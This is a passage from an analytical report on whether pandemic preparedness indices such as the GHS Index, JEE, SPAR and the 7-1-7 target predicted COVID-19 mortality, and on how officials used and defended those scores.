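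The risk environment category, which covers politics and poverty, is the part of the index least specific to epidemics. Within it, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio. Items closer to most people's idea of preparedness had much weaker correlations, at −0.03 for running an emergency operations centre, −0.11 for trained epidemiologists and −0.12 for exercising response plans. The last figure doesn't prove that exercises are useless, because most countries showed no evidence of holding any, and a question on which nearly every country scores zero can't distinguish between them. But the best evidence for the index therefore comes from its questions about society and government in general.

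Jennifer Nuzzo, the study's senior author, drew a stronger conclusion in CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*, saying that countries which had invested in these capacities before the pandemic "had much better outcomes overall". The United States, still the top scorer, was an exception, and CIDRAP reported that 62 countries had lower mortality ratios. The researchers pointed to its low score for risk environment, where it ranked 30th among the 57 high-income countries in the study. They also blamed measures that differed from state to state, rules that delayed tests, and mixed messages to the public. These are mostly failures of conduct that a reader would not have foreseen from the overall score.

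### What happens with other estimates of deaths

Three of the study's eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index, and Nuzzo had co-written its first edition. They declared no competing interests. These ties are a reason to look closely at their choices, but the data are public and they published the result that most weakens their case.

Ledesma and colleagues based their main analysis on the 2021 edition of the index, which researchers scored during the pandemic. A good response might therefore have raised a country's score, rather than the other way around. Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 2019 edition and got nearly identical results. When they added a measure of how strict each government's restrictions were, the coefficient moved slightly further from zero, from −0.21 to −0.27.

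The coefficient became 0.07 when they replaced IHME's excess death estimates with WHO's, and 0.01 when they used *The Economist*'s. Neither differed significantly from zero. Only the risk environment category was still associated with fewer deaths.

The estimates differ most where preparedness scores are lowest. In countries scoring below 40, IHME's figures are generally two to three times WHO's. A difference that large can change the result of the comparison. If another team estimated half as many deaths in the invented unprepared country above, its mortality ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, the same as the prepared country's. With a third as many deaths, it would fall to 0.4, and the unprepared country would have done better.

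Ledesma and colleagues think IHME's estimates may be more accurate. Mortality ratios based on estimates from WHO and *The Economist* correlate moderately with reported COVID-19 deaths, but ratios based on IHME's do not. If WHO and *The Economist* rely more on official reports than IHME does, they may underestimate deaths in countries that report few of their deaths. Researchers who tested bodies in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the country had reported.

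That supports the claim that official counts in poor countries are far too low, but it doesn't show that IHME's estimates are right. In almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia, too few deaths are registered to calculate excess mortality directly, so all three teams estimate it from other facts about each country. If some of those facts reflect wealth or good government, the model could produce part of the link between preparedness and survival. Sub-Saharan Africa has the lowest average score, 32.9, and one of the highest average mortality ratios, 2.85, so errors there would greatly affect the result.

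After adjustment for age and income, better-prepared countries did not do significantly worse in any of the three sets of estimates. They did better only in IHME's estimates, and even that institute's data do not always show a benefit, since Bollyky and colleagues used them and found no link.

### Correcting the death rate one step at a time

The 2024 study by Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues shows how much each correction matters. The table compares two countries with similar incomes, one of which has a score 10 per cent higher. It gives the higher-scoring country's death rate divided by the other's, so a ratio of 0.90 means a death rate 10 per cent lower. The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

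| Death rate | First 100 days | First 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.14) | 1.09 (0.98 to 1.22) |
| Estimated total deaths | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.04) | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.10) |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95) | 0.90 (0.81 to 1.00) |

(The paper's prose gives 1.03 and 0.93 as results for 300 days, but its table, which agrees with the abstract, has them under 100 days.)

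In both periods, including unrecorded deaths lowers the ratio by about a tenth, and adjusting for age lowers it by about another tenth. A study that made only one of these corrections would have found no clear link in either period.

Infections show the same pattern. Reported cases had no significant link with the index, but a score 10 per cent higher went with 13.5 per cent fewer estimated infections after 100 days and 9 per cent fewer after 300. The links were stronger for the JEE and strongest for its detection score, where a score 10 per cent higher went with 27 per cent fewer age-adjusted deaths at 300 days. The detection result is encouraging for the scorecards, because finding cases early is one of the main ways preparation should save lives.

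But these results again depend on IHME's estimates. The researchers also compared excess deaths with reported deaths, as another measure of how many deaths a country misses. Higher-scoring countries missed significantly fewer deaths by IHME's estimates, but not by those of WHO or *The Economist*. Testing rates, which require no model of infections or deaths, had no link with the overall GHS Index score. Rich countries plainly count more of their dead than poor ones, but it is less clear that a higher GHS Index score means better counting among countries with similar incomes.

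A separate analysis of high-income countries avoids some of this difficulty because these countries register most deaths, so fewer have to be estimated with a model. Before vaccines, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with 13 per cent fewer age-adjusted deaths in this group. The confidence interval runs from 25 per cent fewer to 1 per cent more, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Higher scores were also associated with fewer deaths in the other three income groups, but those intervals included no difference.

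### Islands

The island nations of Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest mortality ratios in the 2023 study. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index: Useful for guiding pandemic preparedness*, argue that researchers should analyse islands separately. Many small island states have low scores but lost few people, because they could keep the virus out. Including them in the same regression as other countries makes preparedness look less useful than it may have been elsewhere.

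Boyd and colleagues compared 47 islands with 142 other jurisdictions, adjusting for income and political corruption. Among the non-islands, a score 10 points higher on the index was associated with 26.7 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people, about 14 per cent of their average of 193. The islands averaged 59, and their scores did not predict which would do better.

Border policy probably explains much of the islands' success. According to *Impact of Covid-19 Control Strategies on Health and GDP Growth Outcomes*, places that set out to exclude or eliminate the virus had an age-adjusted excess death rate of −2.1 per 100,000, compared with 166.5 elsewhere. Being surrounded by ocean makes this strategy easier, but governments still have to choose it. The category of islands is also loose. The published version of that study counts the United Kingdom, Haiti and Indonesia as islands, although all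 three have land borders, and leaves out South Korea, which its authors accept could count as a "pseudo-island".

Separating islands from countries with land borders is reasonable, but it does not settle the argument about the data. Boyd and colleagues took their excess deaths from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates, so their finding is not an independent check on the earlier ones. Analysts also already knew that islands had done well when they decided to separate them. A future pandemic would be a better test of whether the index works for countries with land borders.

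### Early benefit or late benefit

Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues found that the link between preparedness and lower mortality was strongest in the first 100 days, when a score 10 per cent higher was associated with 16 per cent fewer age-adjusted deaths, compared with 10 per cent fewer over 300 days. They suggest that prepared countries can mobilise quickly, and that vaccines, trust and people's willingness to follow the rules matter more later. The confidence intervals overlap a great deal, so the apparent weakening of the link could be due to chance.

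Goldschmidt found the opposite order in 20 European countries, where higher preparedness scores went with more reported deaths in July 2020 but fewer a year later. The correlation strengthened from −0.55 in July 2021 to −0.71 by the end of that year. These figures are imprecise because the sample is so small. By a standard calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the July 2021 correlation runs from about −0.80 to −0.14. Boyce saw a similar change of direction among American states within 2020.

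Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues count days from each country's first case, while Goldschmidt uses calendar dates. This difference can't explain the whole conflict, because the first 100 days ended in May or June 2020 in most of Goldschmidt's countries, shortly before he found that higher scores went with more deaths. The choice of countries and the adjustments must matter too. Goldschmidt chose neighbouring countries with roughly similar age structures and used reported deaths without adjusting for age or income.

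In Europe, the order in which the virus arrived probably explains much of the reversal. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares them to castles that look well defended until the invaders reach them. On this account, the low death rates in the early studies reflected the virus's late arrival rather than a good response.

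That is a strong criticism of the early studies, but it doesn't establish that preparedness caused the later improvement. Vaccines had arrived by July 2021, and richer countries could obtain them more easily. The benefits of preparedness should appear early if it helps countries contain the first outbreaks, but late if countries need time to use their capacities. Unless researchers say beforehand which they expect, they can count either pattern in the index's favour. In Goldschmidt's data for July 2021, national income per person, a simpler measure, had a correlation of −0.71 with excess deaths, compared with −0.69 for the index.

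## The view that the scores were never meant as forecasts

Some researchers think both sides in the dispute over correlations are using the wrong test. They say the scorecards are meant to hold governments to their legal duties and show where money is needed, which does not require predicting which countries will lose the fewest people. That is a fair description of SPAR and the JEE, but it fits the GHS Index less well, because its publishers released a ranked list and welcomed its use as a reference during the pandemic. This defense also needs evidence that scoring finds real gaps and leads governments to close them, and that evidence is thin.

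### What the scorecards are for

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, judge the indices by their purpose. They accept that measures are commonly judged by predictive validity. Hospitals that follow their infection-control rules, for example, should have fewer deaths after surgery. But SPAR is meant to hold states to their obligations under the International Health Regulations, and the JEE is meant to find gaps and help countries and donors direct money to them. Both concern what a government does to build its capacities rather than how many of its people later die. Stoto and colleagues therefore ask only whether the scores identify gaps in capacities that are necessary, but not sufficient, for a good outcome.

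They agree that capacity achieves little without political leaders who use it and a public that trusts them. But they think a scorecard meant for accountability can reasonably leave out both, because states can hold one another to a treaty but not to having good leaders or trusting citizens.

Stoto and colleagues also argue that prediction is a reasonable test only where causes and effects are fairly stable. In a pandemic, the effect of any one factor depends on many others, and both the virus and the policies keep changing. They worry that too much attention to prediction will distract researchers from studying in detail how particular responses worked.

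This argument would also undermine using the scores to direct funding. If the value of a laboratory depends so heavily on circumstances that nobody can say beforehand whether it will save lives, a donor can't know whether it is worth paying for. Directing money to a gap assumes that filling it will usually help, which is also a prediction, though a weaker one than a forecast of national death rates. Stoto and colleagues don't apply their own rule consistently either. They cite the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, which linked higher scores to fewer deaths, as a sign that the GHS Index is a good measure of preparedness and social trust together. To be consistent, they should also treat the lack of such a link as evidence against the index.

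The design of the JEE supports their account. Kentikelenis and Seabrooke (2022), in *Governing and Measuring Health Security*, point out that JEE scores appear in the text of each country's report rather than in a comparative dataset, which makes it hard to rank countries by them. Even Bollyky and colleagues, who found no link between the scores and pandemic results, describe them as benchmarks for national action plans.

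### What "necessary but not sufficient" allows

A capacity is necessary for a good outcome if no country does well without it, and sufficient if every country that has it does well. In these 100 invented countries, the capacity is necessary but not sufficient:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Has the capacity | 10 | 40 |
| Lacks the capacity | 0 | 50 |

If "has the capacity" and "good outcome" count as 1 and their opposites as 0, the correlation between them is 0.33. Its size depends on how many of the prepared countries do well. If 40 of them did well instead of 10, it would be 0.82, and if only two did, it would be 0.14. A capacity can therefore be indispensable and still correlate with good outcomes so weakly that a study could easily miss it. If no country had the capacity, the top row would be empty and the correlation could not be calculated.

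The claim requires the bottom left cell to be empty, so a single country that did well without the capacity would refute it. Bollyky and colleagues think there were such countries, including Burundi, which scored only 22.8 overall and 11.4 for detection and reporting on the 2019 GHS Index.

A defender could reply that Burundi's infection and death figures come from a model and may be badly wrong. A low total score also doesn't show that a country lacked the particular capacity it needed. A country may have built that capacity after the scoring, or escaped because of its geography. Any of these replies may be right in a particular case, but together they could explain away almost any exception. For a real test, someone would have to name the capacity, and the minimum level a country needs, before the next epidemic.

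The claim is also hard to reconcile with the GHS Index's use of a weighted sum, which lets good hospitals make up for missing laboratories. If both were necessary, a country's weakest capacity would matter more than its average. The JEE's all-or-nothing levels come closer to treating each capacity as necessary.

Many defenders probably mean only that these capacities make a good outcome more likely. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it implies that, among otherwise similar countries, those with higher scores should have fewer deaths. Testing that depends on the same disputed correlations.

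### The defence by the index's own team

Rose and colleagues, most of whom worked for the three organisations behind the index, made a similar case in 2021. They call the index an inventory of the resources a country can draw on in an emergency, and say it cannot predict whether leaders will choose to use them. It described countries as they were in July 2019, so it could not show what they built or dismantled afterwards. They also think the pandemic confirmed the index's finding that no country was adequately prepared. It did, but that finding applies to every country, so it can't explain why some did much better than others.

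The details of the American result help the team's case more than that general finding does. In its April 2020 article, GHS Index pointed out that the United States had ranked 175th of 195 countries for access to healthcare and had scored 0 for public confidence in government. Anyone looking for gaps in the 2019 results would have seen serious weaknesses despite the country's first-place ranking. But with 140 questions, it is easy to find some in hindsight that match what went wrong. The index also gave the United States a nearly perfect score for detection and reporting, although delayed tests were among the country's early failures.

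Rose and colleagues then looked for signs that countries had built capacity during the pandemic. They used *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths at 100, 300, 400 and 500 days after each country's first case, covering 112 to 128 countries at each point. Countries with earlier cases of SARS or MERS, which are caused by related viruses, had significantly fewer deaths at 100 and 300 days. By day 500 the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.559). Countries that had completed outside assessments such as the JEE had fewer deaths at 100 days, but there was little difference from day 300. The researchers think the other countries had learned during the pandemic and caught up.

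This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not measure any country's capacity after 2019. An early advantage could also fade because the virus reached more places. The results look firmer than they are because the researchers started with all the subindicators in the index and kept dropping the two with the highest p-values until about two-thirds of those left were significant. If countries can build what they lack within a year or so, a score taken before a crisis is less useful, both for forecasting and for deciding which gaps are urgent.

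### How officials and publishers used the ranking

On 26 February 2020, when the United States had detected 15 cases, President Donald Trump read out the index's top ten countries at a press conference. "We're rated number one for being prepared," he said, according to the White House (2020) transcript. A reporter later asked about a warning from the country's public health agency that the virus would inevitably spread. Trump replied, "Whatever happens, we're totally prepared," and soon added, "You see that from the study." He was treating the rank as a forecast, although the study's main finding was that no country was fully prepared. The fact-checking site PolitiFact mentioned that finding and judged that he had cited the ranking accurately.

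Officials in Britain, which ranked second, were also confident. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, England's deputy chief medical officer called the country an "international exemplar" in preparedness at an early press conference. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* later called the belief that Britain was among the best-prepared countries "dangerously mistaken". The index may not have caused that belief, since a government review a year before the pandemic had also praised the country's capabilities. Kentikelenis and Seabrooke observe that governments use poor scores to attract attention and good ones to deflect blame.

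The publishers aren't responsible for everything officials say, and the idea that the index was meant to help countries fill gaps predates the pandemic. On launch day in October 2019, CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* described it as a tool for doing so. But the publishers also encouraged people to read the scores as forecasts. In the 2019 report, Cameron and colleagues wrote that countries should know how prepared their neighbours are "to gauge the likelihood that an outbreak could spread". They divided countries into "most prepared", "more prepared" and "least prepared", with no label for unprepared countries.

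In the April 2020 article, GHS Index noted that people had repeatedly used the index as a reference during the pandemic, and called this "a key goal". The same article gave the United States a separate score of 76.8 on the indicators related to COVID-19 vulnerability. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023) set out to explain the American failure in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, a title that is puzzling only to readers who expect a well-prepared country to do well.

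The publishers have since become more careful. GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) introduces a successor to the index that covers 54 African countries and does not rank them. One section of the report is headed "Measuring capacities not predicting outcomes", but it begins with the claim that most countries with higher GHS Index scores had lower death rates in the pandemic.

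### Whether scoring leads countries to close gaps

Kentikelenis and Seabrooke write that "What gets measured, gets done" was a motto of the American-led partnership that tested external evaluations in five countries in 2015. WHO took over this work, which became the JEE. The chair of the African index's advisory group uses almost the same phrase in the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026).

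The early record was poor. By 2019, 45 per cent of countries had completed and published a JEE or its forerunner, but Cameron and colleagues found only one country, Liberia, that had published details of money in its national budget to address gaps identified in assessments or action plans. Other governments may have funded such work without publishing the details.

The average African score has risen since then, from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5 in 2026, and 52 of the 54 countries gained at least one point. Detection and reporting rose by 20 points, and the number of countries with an agency responsible for biosafety went from one to 12. The Brown University Pandemic Center credits investment by governments and their partners after COVID-19. All 54 countries had scores and went through the pandemic, so there is no unscored group to compare them with to see whether scoring made a difference. Because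 the researchers use public documents, some of the gain could also come from governments publishing more.

Progress was much weaker in some areas that the index had identified as neglected in 2019. Biosecurity, which covers the deliberate misuse of pathogens, still averages only 14.9 out of 100, and oversight of research that could be misused averages 1.9. Eighteen countries no longer show evidence of active commitments to finance health security, while seven new ones do. This pattern suggests that the pandemic influenced governments' priorities more than the scores did.

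Sierra Leone offers a more concrete example of how scoring could help. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes a workshop of two or three days that the country's officials hold each year. People from the human health, animal health, environment and security sectors go through the SPAR and JEE indicators, discuss the year's progress and the evidence for each score, and agree on the results. Participants work in groups that match the technical areas of the national action plan, so low scores go to people who can act on them, although those people are also grading their own work.

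*Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of disease events between 2010 and 2016, in which a 10 per cent rise in capacity scores went with 14 to 20 per cent fewer cross-border events. That is some evidence that the capacities matter, but it doesn't show that scoring a country raises its capacity. A better test would compare countries that had a JEE early with similar countries that had one later. Even that comparison could be biased, because governments choose when to have a JEE, and those that volunteer early may be the most willing to improve.

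### How far governments overrate themselves

In *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026) compared SPAR and JEE scores that the same country received in the same year. The researchers, all WHO staff, had 108 pairs of scores from 93 states between 2016 and 2023. They matched indicators that measured the same thing and converted both tools' five levels to a 100-point scale, at 20 points per level. The self-assessed SPAR scores averaged 13.2 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 10.3 to 16.0), or about two-thirds of a level.

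The gap has narrowed, from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 8 in 2018–2020 and 6 in 2022–2023. Part of the early gap came from the questionnaire that states then answered, which did not use five levels. Bishowkarma and colleagues also think that officials may give themselves credit for having a capacity, while outside experts want to see that it works. Over the whole period, the gap exceeded 20 points for early warning surveillance and for emergency response, two of the capacities a country needs first in an epidemic.

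In the latest period, 25 of 28 matched indicators no longer differed significantly. That is encouraging, but with only 22 pairs, the comparison could have missed fairly large differences. The outside experts in a JEE also start from the government's self-evaluation, so the two sets of scores could converge without either becoming more accurate.

An earlier comparison, *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations*, found correlations between matched items of 0.51 to 0.79, with the JEE scores generally lower. Self-scores can be inflated and still produce correlations like these. If every state overrated itself by the same amount, the ranking would not change. But a state's legal duty concerns the capacity it actually has, so inflation makes SPAR less useful in the role that Stoto and colleagues defend. Kentikelenis and Seabrooke add that WHO has no legal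 mandate to verify the scores that governments send it.

Self-assessment may be good enough for finding the countries most in need. Bishowkarma and colleagues found that the two tools agreed fairly well where a country's average was below 40, though scores near the bottom of a scale have less room to differ. The tools disagreed most between 40 and 80, where a government or donor is most likely to need help telling a working capacity from one that exists mainly on paper.

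## The view that scores should measure action under stress

Other critics think the scorecards measured what a government owned, such as laboratories and plans, when they should have measured how it would decide and act under pressure. COVID-19 provided clear examples of the difference, but scoring a government's likely actions has proved much harder than finding such examples. The best attempt so far measures how quickly countries deal with real outbreaks, though nobody has yet shown that this speed predicts deaths in a pandemic.

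### What the critics say the scorecards missed

Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Its report *COVID-19* (2021) concluded that SPAR, the JEE and the GHS Index had all failed to predict countries' relative performance. These measures took too little account of political leadership, trust in government and the ability to respond fast and adapt. The Panel wanted measures of "operational capacities in real-world stress situations", including the points where coordination and decision-making may fail. It also wanted governments to hold regular drills and immediately fix any weaknesses they found.

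The Panel's chart is weak evidence that the scores failed. It adjusts for age, but it plots JEE scores against only the deaths reported in the 50 days after each country's first death, so it leaves out unrecorded deaths and everything that happened later. But others also thought the scores had failed. The Independent Panel's *The next pandemic threat could emerge anywhere* (2025) quotes the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a body set up by WHO and the World Bank, as saying in October 2020 that current measures "are not predictive".

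In *Explaining covid-19 performance*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give ten reasons why the GHS Index did not predict results. They say it neglected geography and cross-border cooperation, political leadership, national context (such as how centralised a government is), inequality, social security and civil society. They also argue that the index reflected the priorities of rich countries, failed to assess health systems properly and ignored the gap between having a capacity and using it, and that national wealth is a poor guide to performance.

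That last gap matters most to the argument that scores should measure action. The United States scored well for training epidemiologists, but according to Baum and colleagues, political intervention stopped its public health agency from using their expertise. On leadership, they contrast New Zealand's clear, evidence-based communication with leaders in the United States and Brazil who rejected advice on masks and distancing. Social security matters because, however good the contact tracing is, people can't easily isolate if staying home means losing their wages.

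These explanations are plausible, but Baum and colleagues chose them after seeing the results and did not test them across countries. Some have clear exceptions. Baum and colleagues note that New Zealand and Vietnam, which have centralised governments, did well. But France is also centralised and did badly in 2020, while federal Australia did well. Leadership is also hard to score in advance because a different leader may be in office when the emergency comes. Baum and colleagues accept that scoring leadership could politicise the index, and suggest using existing measures of the quality of government. But researchers disagree about whether those measures predicted results, as the earlier studies showed.

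### The United States, New Zealand and Vietnam

The critics often cite these three countries. The JEE row in the table shows summary scores out of 100 from *Preparedness for global health threats*, an analysis by the public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives.

| | United States | New Zealand | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHS Index, 2019 | 1st (83.5) | 35th (54.0) | 50th (49.1) |
| JEE summary score | 87 | 89 | 57 |
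| First confirmed case, 2020 | 20 January | 28 February | 23 January |
| First limits on travel from China | 2 February | 3 February | 1 February |
| First major limits on daily life | 16 March (national advice) | 25 March (lockdown) | 13 February (one commune) |
| Reported deaths per million by end of 2020 | about 1,050 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Reported deaths per million by end of 2021 | about 2,500 | 10 | about 330 |

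WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases outside China. All three governments restricted travel from China within four days, but their responses then differed. In the United States, the test kits sent to state laboratories in early February were faulty, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February. The national advice to avoid gatherings and stay at home came eight weeks after the first confirmed case.

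Vietnam sealed off Son Loi, a commune of about 10,000 people, when the country had 16 known cases. It barred foreign visitors on 22 March and told people nationwide to stay at home from 1 April. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March and locked down six days later, with about 200 known cases and no deaths.

The contrast shows how much early decisions can matter, but it is weaker evidence against the scorecards than it looks. New Zealand is a surprise only on the GHS Index, because its JEE score was slightly higher than the American one. Being an island nation also made its strategy easier. Vietnam is a better counterexample. It ranked only 59th on the JEE and 104th for access to health services but still contained the virus, as Think Global Health pointed out in 2020. That success lasted until mid-2021, when the Delta variant arrived before most people had received a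 vaccine. Reported deaths rose from 35 to more than 32,000 by the end of the year, though the death rate was still far below the American one.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have scored these decisions in 2019. New Zealand's pandemic plan was for influenza, and its government did not adopt its COVID-19 elimination strategy until March 2020, so an inspector in 2019 would have found no sign of it.

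Resolve to Save Lives made a broader comparison of 29 countries, using data up to 1 May 2020. It measured the days between each country's first case and its first public health restrictions, making this one of the few tests of how countries acted in the crisis rather than how many people died. Countries with higher JEE scores did not impose restrictions sooner.

However, the measure doesn't account for how much warning governments had. Many African and South American governments saw the virus coming and imposed restrictions more than a month before their first case, while Japan, Singapore and South Korea had little warning. The measure also makes countries with good laboratories look slow. If two countries impose restrictions on the same day, the one that missed its early cases appears to have acted faster because its first known case came later.

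### Timing real outbreaks

The 7-1-7 target measures speed in a more standard way. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days after it emerges, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. Devpolicy Blog's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* traces the target to a 2021 commentary from Resolve to Save Lives, whose authors included Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

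For a disease not normally present in a country, the clock starts when the first known patient falls ill. For one that is always present, it starts when cases rise above their usual level by a set amount. The seven actions are:

- starting an investigation;
- analysing the outbreak and assessing the risk;
- confirming the cause in a laboratory;
- treating patients and controlling infection in health facilities;
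- starting countermeasures, such as vaccination, in the community;
- informing and involving the public;
- setting up a way to coordinate the response.

Suppose the first patient falls ill on 1 March, a clinic records the case on 6 March, the district health office hears of it on 7 March, and staff complete the last action on 16 March. Detection took five days and notification took one, so both were on time. The response took nine days, which was too long, so the outbreak as a whole missed the target.

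*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applies the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* covers 42 events there. *From 18 countries to yours* (2025), by the 7-1-7 Alliance, which promotes the target, pools 148 outbreaks. The largest study, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,435 events in Thailand. The table shows the percentage of events that met each part of the target. Some outbreaks may appear in more than one row.

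| Outbreaks | Number | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Uganda, 2021–22 | 42 | 52% | 74% | 45% | 24% |
| 18 countries | 148 | 62% | 75% | 47% | 28% |
| Thailand, 2024–25 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The results in the last column look poor partly because a single delay counts as failure. A country that met each part 80 per cent of the time would meet all three only about half the time if the delays were unrelated.

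These results do not show that Thailand is twice as good as the five countries, because Thailand assessed every eligible event for which it had the dates, while officials in the five countries chose events that represented their main risks and had usable records. The type of disease also matters. In the five-country study, six of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers met the whole target, but none of the ten outbreaks of measles, polio or yellow fever did. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) reports that in Zambia 60 per cent of cholera outbreaks met the target, against 33 per cent for mpox and unfamiliar hazards. That comparison rests on only 35 outbreaks, but it suggests that a good record with familiar diseases may be a poor predictor of performance against a new one.

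Bochner and colleagues also recorded 291 factors that had delayed or sped up the work, and found that 85 per cent matched an existing JEE indicator. This counts against the idea that the scorecards covered the wrong subjects. Where the researchers could assign a JEE level to what a country needed, it was usually 4 or 5, near the top of the scale. The JEE missed some problems, including conflict, poor mobile coverage and low public trust. But its main weakness seems to be that officials and experts agree on a level before anyone sees how the system works in an outbreak.

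Timing how an outbreak is detected and handled also shows a government where to spend money. The most common cause of late detection in the five countries was that health workers did not suspect the disease, a problem that a new laboratory would not fix. Nigeria created a fund that could pay for investigations immediately, and its median response time fell from six days to two. *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times*, a 2026 modelling study, suggests that vaccinating within 15 days of an outbreak of measles, cholera, yellow fever or meningitis could prevent a large amount of disease, and that smaller gains in speed would help too.

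However, 7-1-7 has not been shown to predict pandemic performance. Bochner and colleagues proposed testing whether faster countries have less illness and fewer deaths, but did not test this in their study. The target also doesn't cover anything after the early response. The first confirmed American COVID-19 patient went to a clinic in Washington state on 19 January 2020, after four days of symptoms. The clinic alerted health officials promptly, and a federal laboratory confirmed the infection the next day. That case would have met the detection and notification targets, but the country then failed for weeks to test widely.

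Officials usually supply the dates themselves, and deciding when an outbreak emerged takes judgement. This could become a bigger problem now that the target is part of WHO's work programme. The Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, counts how many countries have applied the 7-1-7 approach. This measure rewards countries for having the tool rather than for acting quickly, the fault 7-1-7 was meant to correct.

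### Two exercises before the pandemic

Exercises can test decisions that small outbreaks rarely require, such as how to ration hospital care. The United Kingdom and the United States, the top two countries on the GHS Index, each held a large exercise shortly before COVID-19.

In October 2016, about 950 people from British government departments, the health service and local emergency bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus. Over three days they managed the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic that could kill up to 400,000 people. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. It raised doubts about whether social care services could look after the patients hospitals would need to discharge, and it listed 22 lessons.

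Officials drafted emergency legislation, which became a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Much of the other work stalled when the government moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had completed work on only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons by June 2020. The exercise also started too late in its imaginary epidemic to test whether Britain could stop a virus from spreading. The decision to try to do so set New Zealand and Vietnam apart.

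The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019, with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and how states should request supplies. It also found that the country could not make enough protective equipment and other medical supplies. In September, President Trump had ordered work on faster influenza vaccine production, but the shortages and confusion remained when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

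Both exercises identified problems that soon occurred, and a reader would have learned more from either report than from the country's rank. But these are two famous cases, and people are more likely to remember warnings that came true. A fair test would compare the findings of many exercises with what happened afterwards.

The GHS Index's item on exercising response plans can't provide that test, because it covered only whether there was public evidence of an exercise, not what the exercise found or what the government did next. The item had no clear link to deaths. Neither of these reports was public in 2019. The *New York Times* obtained the American draft in March 2020, and Britain published its report that October. The United States even scored 0 on this item for 2019, the year of Crimson Contagion. In the data from Ledesma and colleagues, the index's item on emergency planning correlated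 more strongly with lower mortality (−0.27) than the item on exercises did (−0.12). That doesn't fit the view that exercises are a better guide than paper plans, though neither figure adjusts for income.

A better item would record how many of an exercise's findings a government had addressed by a set date. Britain would have scored eight out of 22 after more than three years. Such figures are scarce. The Independent Panel counted only 33 simulation exercises and 13 reviews of real emergencies reported to WHO for 2024, and complained that WHO's website gave little analysis of results or follow-up. The Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026) describes exercises as too infrequent and uneven to rely on. Five years after calling for measures of performance under stress, the Panel still listed the lack of a method for assessing operational readiness among the most important unresolved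 problems.

### Matching one capacity to one task

Many things besides preparedness affect deaths in a pandemic, so a more sensitive test compares one capacity with one task that should depend on it. Erin Hulland Frame, a joint first author of the 177-country study, did this for vaccination in a University of Washington thesis, *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (2023). The JEE uses routine measles vaccination to indicate how well a country could deliver vaccines in an emergency. The thesis tests whether countries with higher measles coverage in 2019 delivered COVID-19 vaccines faster and to more people.

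Hulland Frame measured how long after 1 December 2020 each of 134 countries took to give a first dose to 1, 5 and 10 per cent of its population. She also measured each country's average daily pace over its 30 busiest days and the highest share of people it had reached by December 2022. She adjusted for the share of people over 65 and for vaccine hesitancy before the pandemic.

Countries with higher measles coverage reached all three thresholds sooner and eventually vaccinated more of their people. Hulland Frame concludes that specific indicators can predict better than composite scores. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair the scorecards, because the indicator already existed and predicted performance on the task it was supposed to represent.

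The result is fragile, though. Measles coverage was not significantly linked to the peak daily pace, arguably the closest of these measures to a country's ability to deliver doses. It also did not predict which countries reached the thresholds sooner when the analysis stopped at 1 May 2021, although speed mattered a great deal in that period. Among 165 states, provinces and similar areas within six countries, it predicted none of the outcomes. Polio coverage gave much the same results as measles coverage, but coverage with the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine was linked only to reaching 1 per cent sooner and to a faster daily pace.

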